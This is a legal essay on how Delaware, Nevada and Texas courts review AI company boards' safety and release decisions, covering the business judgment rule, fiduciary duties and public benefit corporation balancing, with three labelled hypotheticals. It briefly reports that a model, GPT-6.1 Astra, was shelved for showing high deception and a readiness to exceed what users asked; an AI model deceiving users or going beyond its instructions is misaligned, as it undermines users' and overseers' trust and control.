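# Judicial deference to AI companies' decisions on safety and mission

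## The decisions, the companies and the basic law

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable AI systems. Like other corporations, they have boards of directors and senior executives, who decide when a new model is ready for the public, how much computing power goes to safety research, and how much revenue to give up when tests go badly. The legal question is whether a judge will overrule these leaders if they choose speed over safety, or safety over profit.

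Courts in the United States usually do not review whether a company's directors made a good decision. They apply the business judgment rule, a presumption in favour of directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake. But judges developed the rule in cases about banks, manufacturers and mergers, where the people who stood to lose were mostly the company's own investors. A badly tested AI model can hurt people who own no stock in its maker and have never used its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written a public mission into their charters, which may give a court something to enforce besides profit.

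### Three test decisions

The public record of the real episodes has gaps, so the three decisions below, including their numbers, are invented to give us cases with fixed facts. Each roughly corresponds to something OpenAI or Anthropic did.

In the hypothetical early release, a board cuts the safety testing of a new model from eight weeks to two, against its safety team's advice, because a rival is about to launch and the directors want to match it. The nearest real case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024. Testers compressed its evaluations into one week over employees' complaints, the Sun Journal reported, although they expected the model to pass. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses models for severe risks, later admitted that the launch date had squeezed the tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product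 launch*. Executives set launch dates more often than boards do, but the hypothetical gives the decision to the board because most of the case law is about directors.

In the invented case of the safety budget cut, a company's leaders let safety research fall from 10% of its computing power to 2%. Computing power means time on the specialised chips that train and run models, and researchers can do little without it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power over four years to a "superalignment" team, which was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites unnamed people who said the team never received that share. Quartz noted that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned.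 A New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, later put the real share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI's case only loosely resembles the invented one, because OpenAI made its pledge in public, and breaking a public promise can raise questions of deception that a quiet internal cut does not.

In the costly delay, a board holds a finished model back for six months on safety grounds and the company loses $5 billion of revenue. OpenAI did something similar on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond what users had asked. The company had already announced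 in August that it was delaying its Astra release while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic made a comparable decision in April 2026, when it cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software.

A judge will focus less on the percentages and weeks than on what the directors had read before they voted and whether any of them stood to gain. A court can view the same two-week test period quite differently depending on those facts.

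### Directors, officers and stockholders

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. Stockholders own its shares and elect its directors. The directors, as a board, choose and supervise the chief executive and the other senior executives, called officers, and the officers hire everyone else. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the company's business under the board's direction, so a stockholder who wants a different launch date has no right to order one. She can vote for other directors, sell her shares or, in some circumstances, go to court. The safety team in the early release has less power than a stockholder, because its members are employees and can only advise under corporate law.

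Directors and officers owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's property. The duty of care requires them to gather the important facts that are reasonably available and consider them before deciding. A board that approved the early release without looking at the safety team's findings would have trouble showing that it had met this duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit, not their own. A director who voted for the early release because his bonus depended on a launch before the end of the quarter would have a loyalty problem, however carefully he had read the findings.

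When directors breach these duties, they normally injure the company, so the claim belongs to the company. But the board controls the company's lawsuits, and boards seldom sue their own members. Courts therefore developed the derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. If she wins, the money goes to the company rather than to her. Stockholders can sue in their own names over wrongs that injure them directly, such as a scheme that dilutes their votes.

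Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay on its own governance that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. It concluded that the main ways of holding directors to account all push them towards stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic had reason to put the point strongly, because it was explaining why it wanted a different arrangement, but its account of the default rules is about right. The main exception is that creditors of an insolvent company can also bring derivative suits.

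This makes the costly delay more likely to draw a lawsuit than the early release or the safety budget cut. The delay loses the company $5 billion in revenue, and its stockholders have the right to sue over it. The early release mostly endangers people who have no such right. The stockholders may well profit from it, and they have reason to complain only if something goes wrong and the company loses money. Stockholders may have no wish to sue over the safety budget cut, since its first visible effect is to save money.

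A charity, by contrast, is an organisation, in the United States usually a nonprofit corporation, whose assets must serve a public purpose and may not go to private owners. It has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. The public cannot easily sue as a body, so the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on its behalf. These rules matter for AI mainly because OpenAI started as a charity. OpenAI, Inc. has been a Delaware nonprofit corporation since 2015, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, describes as "all of humanity". On that basis, Attorney General Kathleen Jennings opened a review in October 2024, when news came out that OpenAI planned to convert its business into a new kind of for-profit company.

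### What directors should do and what a court will check

In corporate law, the rule directors should follow differs from the test courts apply to their decisions. The standard of conduct is the rule directors should follow when they decide. The standard of review is the test a judge applies afterwards, when someone asks the court to hold the directors liable or undo what they did, and it is usually much easier to meet. In much of the law the two standards are the same. A driver, for example, should take reasonable care, and after an accident a jury decides whether she did.

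The gap is clearest in the duty of care. Directors should act with the care that an ordinarily prudent person would use in their position. But when a stockholder sues, a Delaware judge who applies the business judgment rule will not decide whether they were prudent. The suit fails unless the stockholder can show bad faith, a conflict of interest, or something like gross negligence in how the directors informed themselves. Directors who were on both sides of a deal or otherwise had a stake in the outcome face a much stricter test, entire fairness. They must prove that both the process and the price were fair.

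So a board could cut testing from eight weeks to two, fall short of what a prudent board would have done, and still win in court. A judge who dismissed the suit would not have found that the release was safe, or even sensible. Readers of news coverage can easily miss this, because "the court sided with the company" sounds like approval. A board's own lawyers may advise more caution before a vote than any judge would later demand, because they are advising on the standard of conduct.

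### Why Delaware, and why no jury

American courts generally judge a director's duties by the law of the state where the company is incorporated (legally formed), wherever its offices are. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. Most large American companies are also incorporated there, which is why Delaware supplies much of the country's law on what directors may do.

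Delaware's Court of Chancery hears most of these disputes. It descends from the English courts of equity and, like them, sits without a jury. One judge hears the witnesses, settles the facts, applies the law and publishes a written opinion, which the losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. The judges are specialists who hear cases about boards and mergers every week. In a dispute over the early release, a single judge who knows a great deal about corporate boards, and perhaps very little about machine learning, would weigh the safety team's evidence against the chief executive's.

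Besides awarding money, the court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and it can move quickly when a case is urgent. In theory, a stockholder could therefore ask it to block a model's release. The early release leaves two weeks for this, and the stockholder would first have to learn that the board had cut the testing.

A suit over Meta is fairly typical of the Court of Chancery's work. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, union pension funds and other stockholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's directors to stop a stock plan. They argue that the plan would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares while he tightens his voting control. Chancery judges are used to examining such complaints about self-interest closely, but a complaint that Meta had tested a model too little would be much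 less familiar to them. Someone injured by a model would normally sue for damages in a different court, often with a jury, and under different law.

Companies can also move their incorporation out of Delaware. *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) reports that Dell's stockholders voted in June 2026, with 97% approval, to reincorporate in Texas, which will send the company's legal disputes to courts more friendly to business.

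### How the companies are organised

Five American developers come up throughout the debate about AI and corporate law. Two are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation | Who chooses the directors | Shares on the stock market |
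|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | The Foundation | No |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware | A trust elects the majority | Since November 2026 |
| Google | Ordinary for-profit; its parent is Alphabet | Delaware | Stockholders | Yes |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | Delaware | Stockholders, with Zuckerberg in control of the vote | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit | Texas | Stockholders, with Elon Musk in control of the vote | Since June 2026 |

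OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace any of them at any time. It has this power although it held only 26% of the stock at the restructuring, when Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The two boards share most of their members, so in practice the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November 2026 that the company expects to be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

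Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest public offering in history. Trading on Nasdaq began on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new stockholders have very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the offering's disclosure document, describes three special classes of stock that carry votes but no right to profits. The first belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The second goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes only on certain limited matters. The third is a single share, held by a company the founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election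 of the remaining directors. An investor who objected to a costly delay could not realistically vote the board out, so the right to sue matters more to her than it would at a company with ordinary voting.

Google and Meta are conventional profit-making companies. xAI also began as one, in Nevada in March 2023. It soon became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, but dropped that status in May 2024. A year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Those who control a company's votes can remove a public purpose from its charter. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Texas corporation in which Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share offering. A stockholder who wanted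 to challenge one of xAI's release decisions would now have to sue SpaceX's directors and officers under Texas law.

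## The business judgment rule and what defeats it

A stockholder who challenges a board's decision in Delaware has to overcome the business judgment rule. The state's Supreme Court described the rule in Aronson v. Lewis (1984) as "a presumption that in making a business decision" the directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that their action was in "the best interests of the company".

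H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis*, part of an online law casebook, recounts that Meyers Parking Systems hired a 47% stockholder as a consultant for $150,000 a year, which the plaintiff thought grossly excessive. The court ruled for the board because a 47% stake did not by itself prove that the stockholder controlled the directors, and the plaintiff had little else to show it.

Lawyers disagree about what the presumption does. Some think it only raises the standard for liability from ordinary negligence to something like gross negligence. Others treat it as a rule of abstention, under which a court does not look at the merits at all unless one of the rule's conditions is missing. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* describes both views. Delaware's courts mostly abstain. Under the first view, a judge reviewing the early release would still ask how reckless it was to test for only two weeks,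 while a judge who abstains would not reach that question.

### How a judge works through a case

Suppose the early release happened at an ordinary for-profit company such as Alphabet, which has no public mission in its charter. The judge would ask who made the decision. The rule covers a deliberate choice to do nothing, but it does not cover directors who abdicated their role or whose failure to act was not a conscious decision. If the chief executive set the launch date and the board never discussed it, the directors made no judgment for the rule to protect. The claim against them would be for failure to monitor, which has its own test.

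If the board did vote, the judge turns to what the directors knew, where the test is gross negligence.

According to the State of Delaware's website, the business judgment rule applies so long as a majority of the directors have no conflicting interest. *Disloyalty Without Limits*, a 2006 critique, objects that this approach lets conflicted directors join the discussion and even vote. It argues that the rule exists to protect risk-taking, and that harm from a conflict does not come from taking risks. A majority without conflicts is not always enough, because a controlling stockholder who stands on both sides of a deal can taint it however the other directors vote.

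The remaining requirements are good faith and rationality. A decision made in good faith stands if it can be attributed to "any rational business purpose". Directors meet this test so easily that stockholders rarely win on it.

A stockholder who defeats the presumption can still lose if the directors prove entire fairness. It is hard to say what that would mean for a model release. Courts developed the test for deals, where a judge can compare what the company paid with what it got, but a release has no price and no counterparty. The directors would presumably have to show that the release was fair to the company and its stockholders, but not that it was fair to other people the model might hurt.

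### What the Trans Union board did not read

Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985) is the best-known case of directors who failed to inform themselves. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company whose stock traded at about $38. In September 1980 he went to Jay Pritzker, a takeover investor, and proposed a sale at $55 a share. He had picked the figure by working out how much debt a buyer could repay from the company's cash flow, and nobody had calculated what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted the board's answer within three days.

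Most of the directors came to the Saturday meeting without knowing its purpose. They listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes and approved the sale after about two hours. They had no written summary or valuation, and the draft merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. The chief financial officer, who had learned of the offer that morning, told them that $55 was within the fair range but "at the beginning of the range". His department had studied what price a buyout could support, but Van Gorkom had neither looked at the study nor asked him to bring it to the board. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

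In the majority opinion, reprinted in H2O's *The Duty of Care*, the court acknowledged that the directors knew the company well and that four of the five outside directors were chief executives. The price was far above the market price, and holders of almost 70% of the shares later voted for the deal. The court still found the directors grossly negligent. It judged their decision by the information they had when they made it, and it treated Pritzker's deadline as another reason to ask questions. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million.

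A board that approved the early release after a short talk from the chief executive, without reading the safety team's findings, would closely resemble Trans Union's board. A rival's launch date would probably not excuse the directors, just as Pritzker's deadline did not excuse Trans Union's.

But Van Gorkom is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It is the only case in which Delaware's courts made disinterested directors pay for breaching the duty of care, and H2O doubts that they would do so on the same facts today. It also concerned the sale of a whole company. Delaware's statutes require a board to approve such a sale but not a product launch, however dangerous the product.

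### Relying on the safety team, or overriding it

Directors cannot test a model themselves, and Delaware law does not require them to. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on reports from the company's officers and employees. They may also rely on outside experts, if the board chose them with reasonable care and reasonably believed the subject was within their competence. So if a company's safety team reports that a model is ready, and the board releases it for that reason, the directors have a strong defence even if the team is wrong.

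Directors don't have to read everything themselves. In the Disney litigation, which arose from a president's severance pay, stockholders complained that two members of the pay committee had not seen an expert's written analysis. The Delaware Supreme Court (2006) held that they could rely on colleagues who had described it to them accurately. By the same logic, directors could rely on an accurate summary from the head of safety without reading a 200-page evaluation.

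In Van Gorkom the court held that directors are protected in relying on a report only if it is pertinent to the decision and they do not rely on it blindly. A report on whether a model helps hackers does not protect a board's decision about biological weapons. If the team that wrote the report said it had finished only a quarter of its tests, a board that relied on the report would have to take that into account.

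When the board overrides its safety team in the early release, it loses the protection of section 141(e) on that point, because directors cannot claim to have relied on advice they rejected. But rejecting the advice is not itself a breach of duty. The business judgment rule still applies, and the directors can cite the safety team's report as evidence that they informed themselves. They are therefore in a better position on the duty of care than if they had never asked for the team's advice.

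The directors might say that they relied on someone else, such as a chief executive who thought two weeks were enough. The statute's wording requires expert competence only of outside advisers, so it could even protect directors who relied on a sales director's assurance that a model is safe. I would not expect a judge to read it that broadly, since the directors must still have relied in good faith. A board that believed the sales director over its own specialists would need to explain why.

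### Bad faith and waste

The Disney case also contains the fullest account of bad faith. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after about a year, which entitled him to roughly $130 million under his contract. The committee that approved his terms had fallen well short of best practice. For example, it had no single document showing what an early dismissal would cost. But its members had seen enough figures to know the likely size of the payout, and the court found no gross negligence.

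The Delaware Supreme Court also distinguished bad faith from carelessness. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company or consciously disregard their responsibilities. Gross negligence alone is never enough. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the Court of Chancery had described conscious disregard as a "we don't care about the risks" attitude. The Supreme Court upheld the definition the lower court used after the trial and saw no real difference between it and the earlier phrase.

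The responsibilities in this phrase are those that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors who thought hard about lawsuits and lost customers but gave no thought to harm to strangers would probably not have acted in bad faith. An email reading "don't send me the safety report until after launch" would be much more dangerous for them, because it suggests that they chose not to know what was in the report.

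Directors also act in bad faith if they intend to break the law, even if doing so is profitable. This rule matters more as legislatures regulate AI. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If cutting the tests to two weeks violated the company's own framework, and the directors knew it, a stockholder could argue that they knowingly broke the law and so lost the protection of the business judgment rule.

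The last way for a stockholder to defeat the rule is to prove waste, meaning an exchange "so one sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment" could think the company had received adequate value. Disney's stockholders argued that Ovitz's contract gave him an incentive to get himself fired. The court answered that the terms served the rational purpose of persuading him to leave a very lucrative job.

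### Who pays damages

Van Gorkom alarmed boards and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7). It lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, so that directors owe no damages for breaching the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* describes such clauses as now "ubiquitous".

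Exculpation removes only directors' liability for monetary damages. A court can still issue an injunction against directors who were grossly negligent, which may be useful before a model's release but does very little afterwards.

Since August 2022, Delaware has also let companies exculpate senior officers, but less fully than directors. Under the Delaware Code, exculpation cannot cover any claim against an officer "by or in the right of the corporation", including derivative suits. If a botched release costs the company billions, the claim is derivative because the loss is the company's. The chief executive could therefore owe damages for gross negligence, while the directors who approved the same launch would owe nothing.

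| Protection | Directors | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Yes | Probably, but less settled |
| Reliance on reports under section 141(e) | Yes | Not in the statute's wording |
| Exculpation when stockholders sue for themselves | Yes, if the charter provides it | Yes, if the charter provides it, for certain senior officers |
| Exculpation in derivative suits | Yes, if the charter provides it | No |

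A head of safety may not count as an officer for this purpose. The statute covers a list of top posts, the highly paid executives named in a company's securities filings, and people who have agreed in writing to be treated as officers. The law firm Perkins Coie cites a Delaware decision that having "officer" in one's title is not enough.

It is less clear whether the business judgment rule itself protects executives. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, which suggests that they should get the same deference. In Disney, it upheld the chief executive's and general counsel's decisions about Ovitz's dismissal as protected business judgments. But neither side had disputed that officers and directors should get the same treatment, so the ruling does little to settle the question. The argument against deference is that the statute gives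 the board the power to manage, while officers are agents who carry out its instructions. In 2012, a federal judge in California refused to apply that state's version of the rule to the former chief executive of IndyMac, a failed bank. This uncertainty matters at AI companies because executives set most launch dates and computing budgets.

### Stock pay and rival holdings

Many directors and executives of AI companies own a great deal of stock and get richer when a launch succeeds, but that alone does not make them conflicted. The Delaware Code defines a material interest as a benefit that the stockholders do not generally share and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. If a launch lifts the stock price by 5%, a director who holds $200 million of stock gains $10 million, but every other stockholder also gains 5%.

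Courts decide whether a director has a conflict by comparing the director's interests with the stockholders'. If a launch enriches all of them at the public's expense, there is no conflict under corporate law. A bonus tied to the launch date does create a conflict, because the other stockholders don't receive it. So does a loan that the director can repay only if the share price jumps this month.

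A founder's stake in a rival is a more serious problem. If he votes for the costly delay and the rival picks up the customers, he gains from the loss to the company that delayed. Tesla stockholders made a related complaint in June 2024, when they sued Elon Musk in the Court of Chancery for founding xAI and allegedly diverting talent and resources to it. A stake in a supplier can give a founder a reason to favor an early launch, if launching early means buying more of the supplier's chips.

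Delaware made such claims harder to win in March 2025, when its legislature passed SB 21. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) called the result a win for founders, insiders and private equity owners. The bill created safe harbours in section 144 of the corporation statute. If a conflicted director discloses the important facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can no longer undo it or award damages because of the conflict. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that most deals with a controlling stockholder now need approval from either an independent committee or the disinterested stockholders, where the case law had required both.

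Under the bill, courts also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party, if the board has found that she meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut that presumption. Anthropic's directors can benefit now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, but OpenAI's cannot until it lists.

In Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group, decided on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected a stockholder's argument that SB 21 unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears fiduciary claims, and that older statutes, including the one on exculpation, also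 limit what it can award.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a model release. The legislature wrote section 144 mainly for deals between a company and its insiders, and a release is not a deal. The part on controlling stockholders is broader, since it covers any act that gives the controller a "financial or other benefit" that the other stockholders do not share. Under the statute's wording, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's LTBT both appear to be controlling stockholders, because each can elect a majority of its company's board. An investor angry about a costly delay might argue that the delay gave the controller such a benefit by advancing the mission. That argument would be novel, and probably weak where the mission is already in the charter.

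### Safety spending and stockholder value

Stockholders might object to what directors were trying to achieve as well as to how they decided. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, write that the norm in Delaware is that stockholders' returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. They add that the business judgment rule gives safety-minded managers a lot of room in practice. Three cases show how much room managers have.

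In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends, cut the price of his cars and build a huge new plant. He said openly that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people and that the stockholders had made enough. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a company exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it also said that judges "are not business experts" and let Ford go ahead with the plant.

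Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, fared better in court. He refused to install lights for night games, although every other major league team played them. A minority stockholder sued, claiming that Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and cared more about the neighbourhood than about profit. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), an Illinois appeals court rejected the suit. The court itself suggested a business reason for his refusal, since a worse neighbourhood might keep fans away and reduce the value of the ballpark.

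Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified advertising site craigslist, adopted three measures to limit the influence of eBay, which owned the other 28% of the company. They said they were protecting a culture of public service. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down two of the measures because directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy that they admit is not meant to increase its value for stockholders. The ruling is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The court applied stricter tests than the business judgment rule because Newmark and Buckmaster were entrenching their own control, and nobody asked it to make craigslist charge higher fees.

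An ordinary company can therefore spend heavily on safety if its directors can connect the spending to the stockholders' long-term interests. They could cite lawsuits, regulation, customers' trust or the difficulty of hiring researchers who worry about the risks. A judge will not check their calculations. The directors become vulnerable to a legal challenge if they announce that stockholders will never benefit and that this doesn't matter to them.

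### Nevada and Texas

*Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) notes that SB 21 was partly a response to companies leaving Delaware, which lawyers call "DExit". Nevada and Texas compete for these companies by writing deference into their statutes.

In Nevada, directors and officers owe damages only if a plaintiff rebuts the presumption in their favour and proves a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. This protection applies without a charter clause. In Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court (2020), which concerned a failed insurer, the Nevada Supreme Court confirmed that gross negligence is not enough. Nevada's statute also lets directors consider the interests of society and does not require them to put stockholders first.

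Texas passed a similar law in 2025. It applies automatically to companies with listed voting shares, which now include SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Stockholders have no claim unless they rebut the presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Officers get the same protection as directors. A Texas board would win a stockholder suit even if it approved an early release as carelessly as Trans Union's board approved its merger.

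### The three decisions under the rule

Whether a court would defer to the directors' decision to release the model early depends heavily on the record of how they made it. If the directors of a Delaware company heard from the head of safety for an hour, asked what the missing six weeks of tests would have covered, looked at an estimate of the customers they might lose to the rival, and wrote down their reasons, a stockholder's suit would probably fail before trial, even if the model later did serious damage. If instead the chief executive emailed the directors on a Friday to say that testing had gone fine, and they all replied with their consent, a court might well find gross negligence. But the directors would pay no damages if the charter had an exculpation clause, and an injunction could do little once the model had been released. The chief executive faces a greater risk of liability,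 particularly if he knew that testing had not gone fine.

A stockholder challenging the safety budget cut may struggle to find any board decision behind it. Executives usually allocate computing power, and safety research's share could fall from 10% to 2% over several quarters without a vote. If the directors did vote, they could easily name a rational purpose, since chips that serve customers bring in revenue and chips used for safety research mostly don't. An executive whose bonus depended on that revenue would face harder questions about his motives. Even then, the stockholder would have to show what the cut had cost the company.

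The costly delay is the most likely of the three to provoke a suit and perhaps the easiest to defend. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited deception and a tendency to exceed users' instructions. Those are safety concerns, but they are also defects that customers would care about, so an ordinary company could give the same explanation. The $5 billion of lost revenue would not change the result, because a judge applying the rule does not weigh that loss against the benefits of caution. The delay could be harder to defend if a founder had a large stake in a rival. If he were one of nine directors, disclosed the stake and left the vote to the others, the rule would probably still hold. If he controlled the company and pushed the delay through, he might have to prove that it was fair.

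## The balancing duty in public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh other people's interests for those people's own sake, so they can spend on safety without showing that it benefits stockholders. In principle, a judge could therefore examine whether Anthropic's board considered the public before it released a model. The practical effect of this duty depends on a few short sections of Delaware's statute and one recent ruling.

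### Three interests and no ranking

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be any "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. This definition is wide enough to cover both a promise to make AI safer and a promise to make it cheaper.

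Under Section 365(a), the directors "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. A hospital that loses its records because a hacker used the company's new model is materially affected, even if the charter doesn't mention hospitals. So even a PBC whose stated benefit had nothing to do with safety would have to consider the harm its models might do.

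The statute does not rank the three interests or give any of them a minimum weight. It also gives the hospital no way to challenge how directors balance them. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone on account of an interest in the stated benefit or an interest affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders who own enough shares can enforce the balancing duty.

Section 365(b) protects directors against stockholders as well. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if a balancing decision is "informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

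### The MPower ruling

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and nearly two dozen of these companies now trade on public markets or plan to, but the law firm Weil describes the case law on their directors' duties as scarce. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Cook issued the first written ruling on the duties of a PBC's directors when control of the company changes hands. The ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), dismissed a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing, which lends to international students.

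MPower's loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise money from new investors. Two funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered $20 million more if they could also convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 at which its last financing round, in 2021, had valued them. The conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, looked for a better offer, and approved the deal in March. By then, holders of more than half the stock had objected in writing and asked for a vote, but they were never given one.

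At an ordinary company, this deal would have triggered the Revlon rule, from a 1986 case. Under that rule, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders, and a judge checks whether they acted reasonably. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue price alone, because section 365(a) requires them to weigh other interests too. He left open whether a judge should still check that a PBC board balanced the interests reasonably in such a sale, a test he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He did not have to decide, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough to get past section 365(b).

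The plaintiffs' complaint challenged only the search for a better offer, which concerns the stockholders' money. They did not argue that the committee had failed to do any balancing until a later brief, which was too late, and they had never used their right to inspect the company's records for evidence. Cooley (2026), another law firm, points out that MPower's directors won because nobody had properly pleaded a failure to balance. The directors' records did not have to show any balancing. The case is therefore little guide to how a judge would treat a board that had weighed safety against revenue. No Delaware court appears to have held that a PBC board got the balance wrong.

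### How close section 365(b) comes to the business judgment rule

*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) argues that section 365(b) is a statutory version of the business judgment rule. It cites Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote in 2014 that the rule would protect a board's good-faith balancing. The statute's terms closely match the rule's. "Informed" corresponds to the duty of care and "disinterested" to the duty of loyalty. Cook read the words about ordinary, sound judgment as the test for waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company got nothing in return for what it gave.

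One can reasonably argue that section 365(b) is stricter, because PBC directors have more to be informed about. An ordinary board considering the early release could look only at revenue, lawsuits and lost customers, while a PBC's board must also learn about the people the model could hurt. The statute does not define "informed". Cook notes that the 2025 safe harbour for conflicted deals expressly refers to gross negligence, while section 365(b) contains no standard. If a court required directors to inform themselves reasonably, rather than just without recklessness, more boards would fail. But he suggests this only for changes of control, where Delaware's courts already use a reasonableness test. A model release is not a change of control, so gross negligence is the more likely standard.

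In other ways, section 365(b) protects directors more than the ordinary rule does. It does not explicitly require good faith, though a judge would probably read that condition in, since otherwise directors who knowingly broke the law could claim protection. Section 365(b) also treats directors who meet its conditions as having fulfilled their duty, whereas an exculpation clause only removes their liability for damages. Cook relied on this difference when he dismissed the claim that the two funds had helped MPower's directors breach their duties, since the funds could not have helped with a breach that had not occurred. By the same logic, a stockholder could not get an injunction against a PBC board that met those conditions.

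PBC directors seem to get about the same deference as other directors, but they have to study more before they get it. How much more depends on one sentence in Cook's opinion, which says that plaintiffs who claim PBC directors did not reasonably inform themselves must plead this "as to the three interests" the directors have to balance. Cooley takes this to mean all three. On that reading, directors who spent a month on the revenue forecast and never opened the safety report would keep their protection, because they were informed about one interest. That would make the balancing duty nearly pointless, and Cook was not ruling on such a board. He may have meant only that a complaint about money alone is not enough, which fits the facts and the statute better, but a later court will have to settle the question.

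### Whether a board may ignore the benefit

Supporters and critics alike often say the PBC form allows directors to balance interests but does not require it. Anthropic leaned the same way in its 2023 essay, writing that the form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of deploying a system and makes such balancing "legally permissible". After the MPower ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton used stronger language, reading the law to mean that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026).

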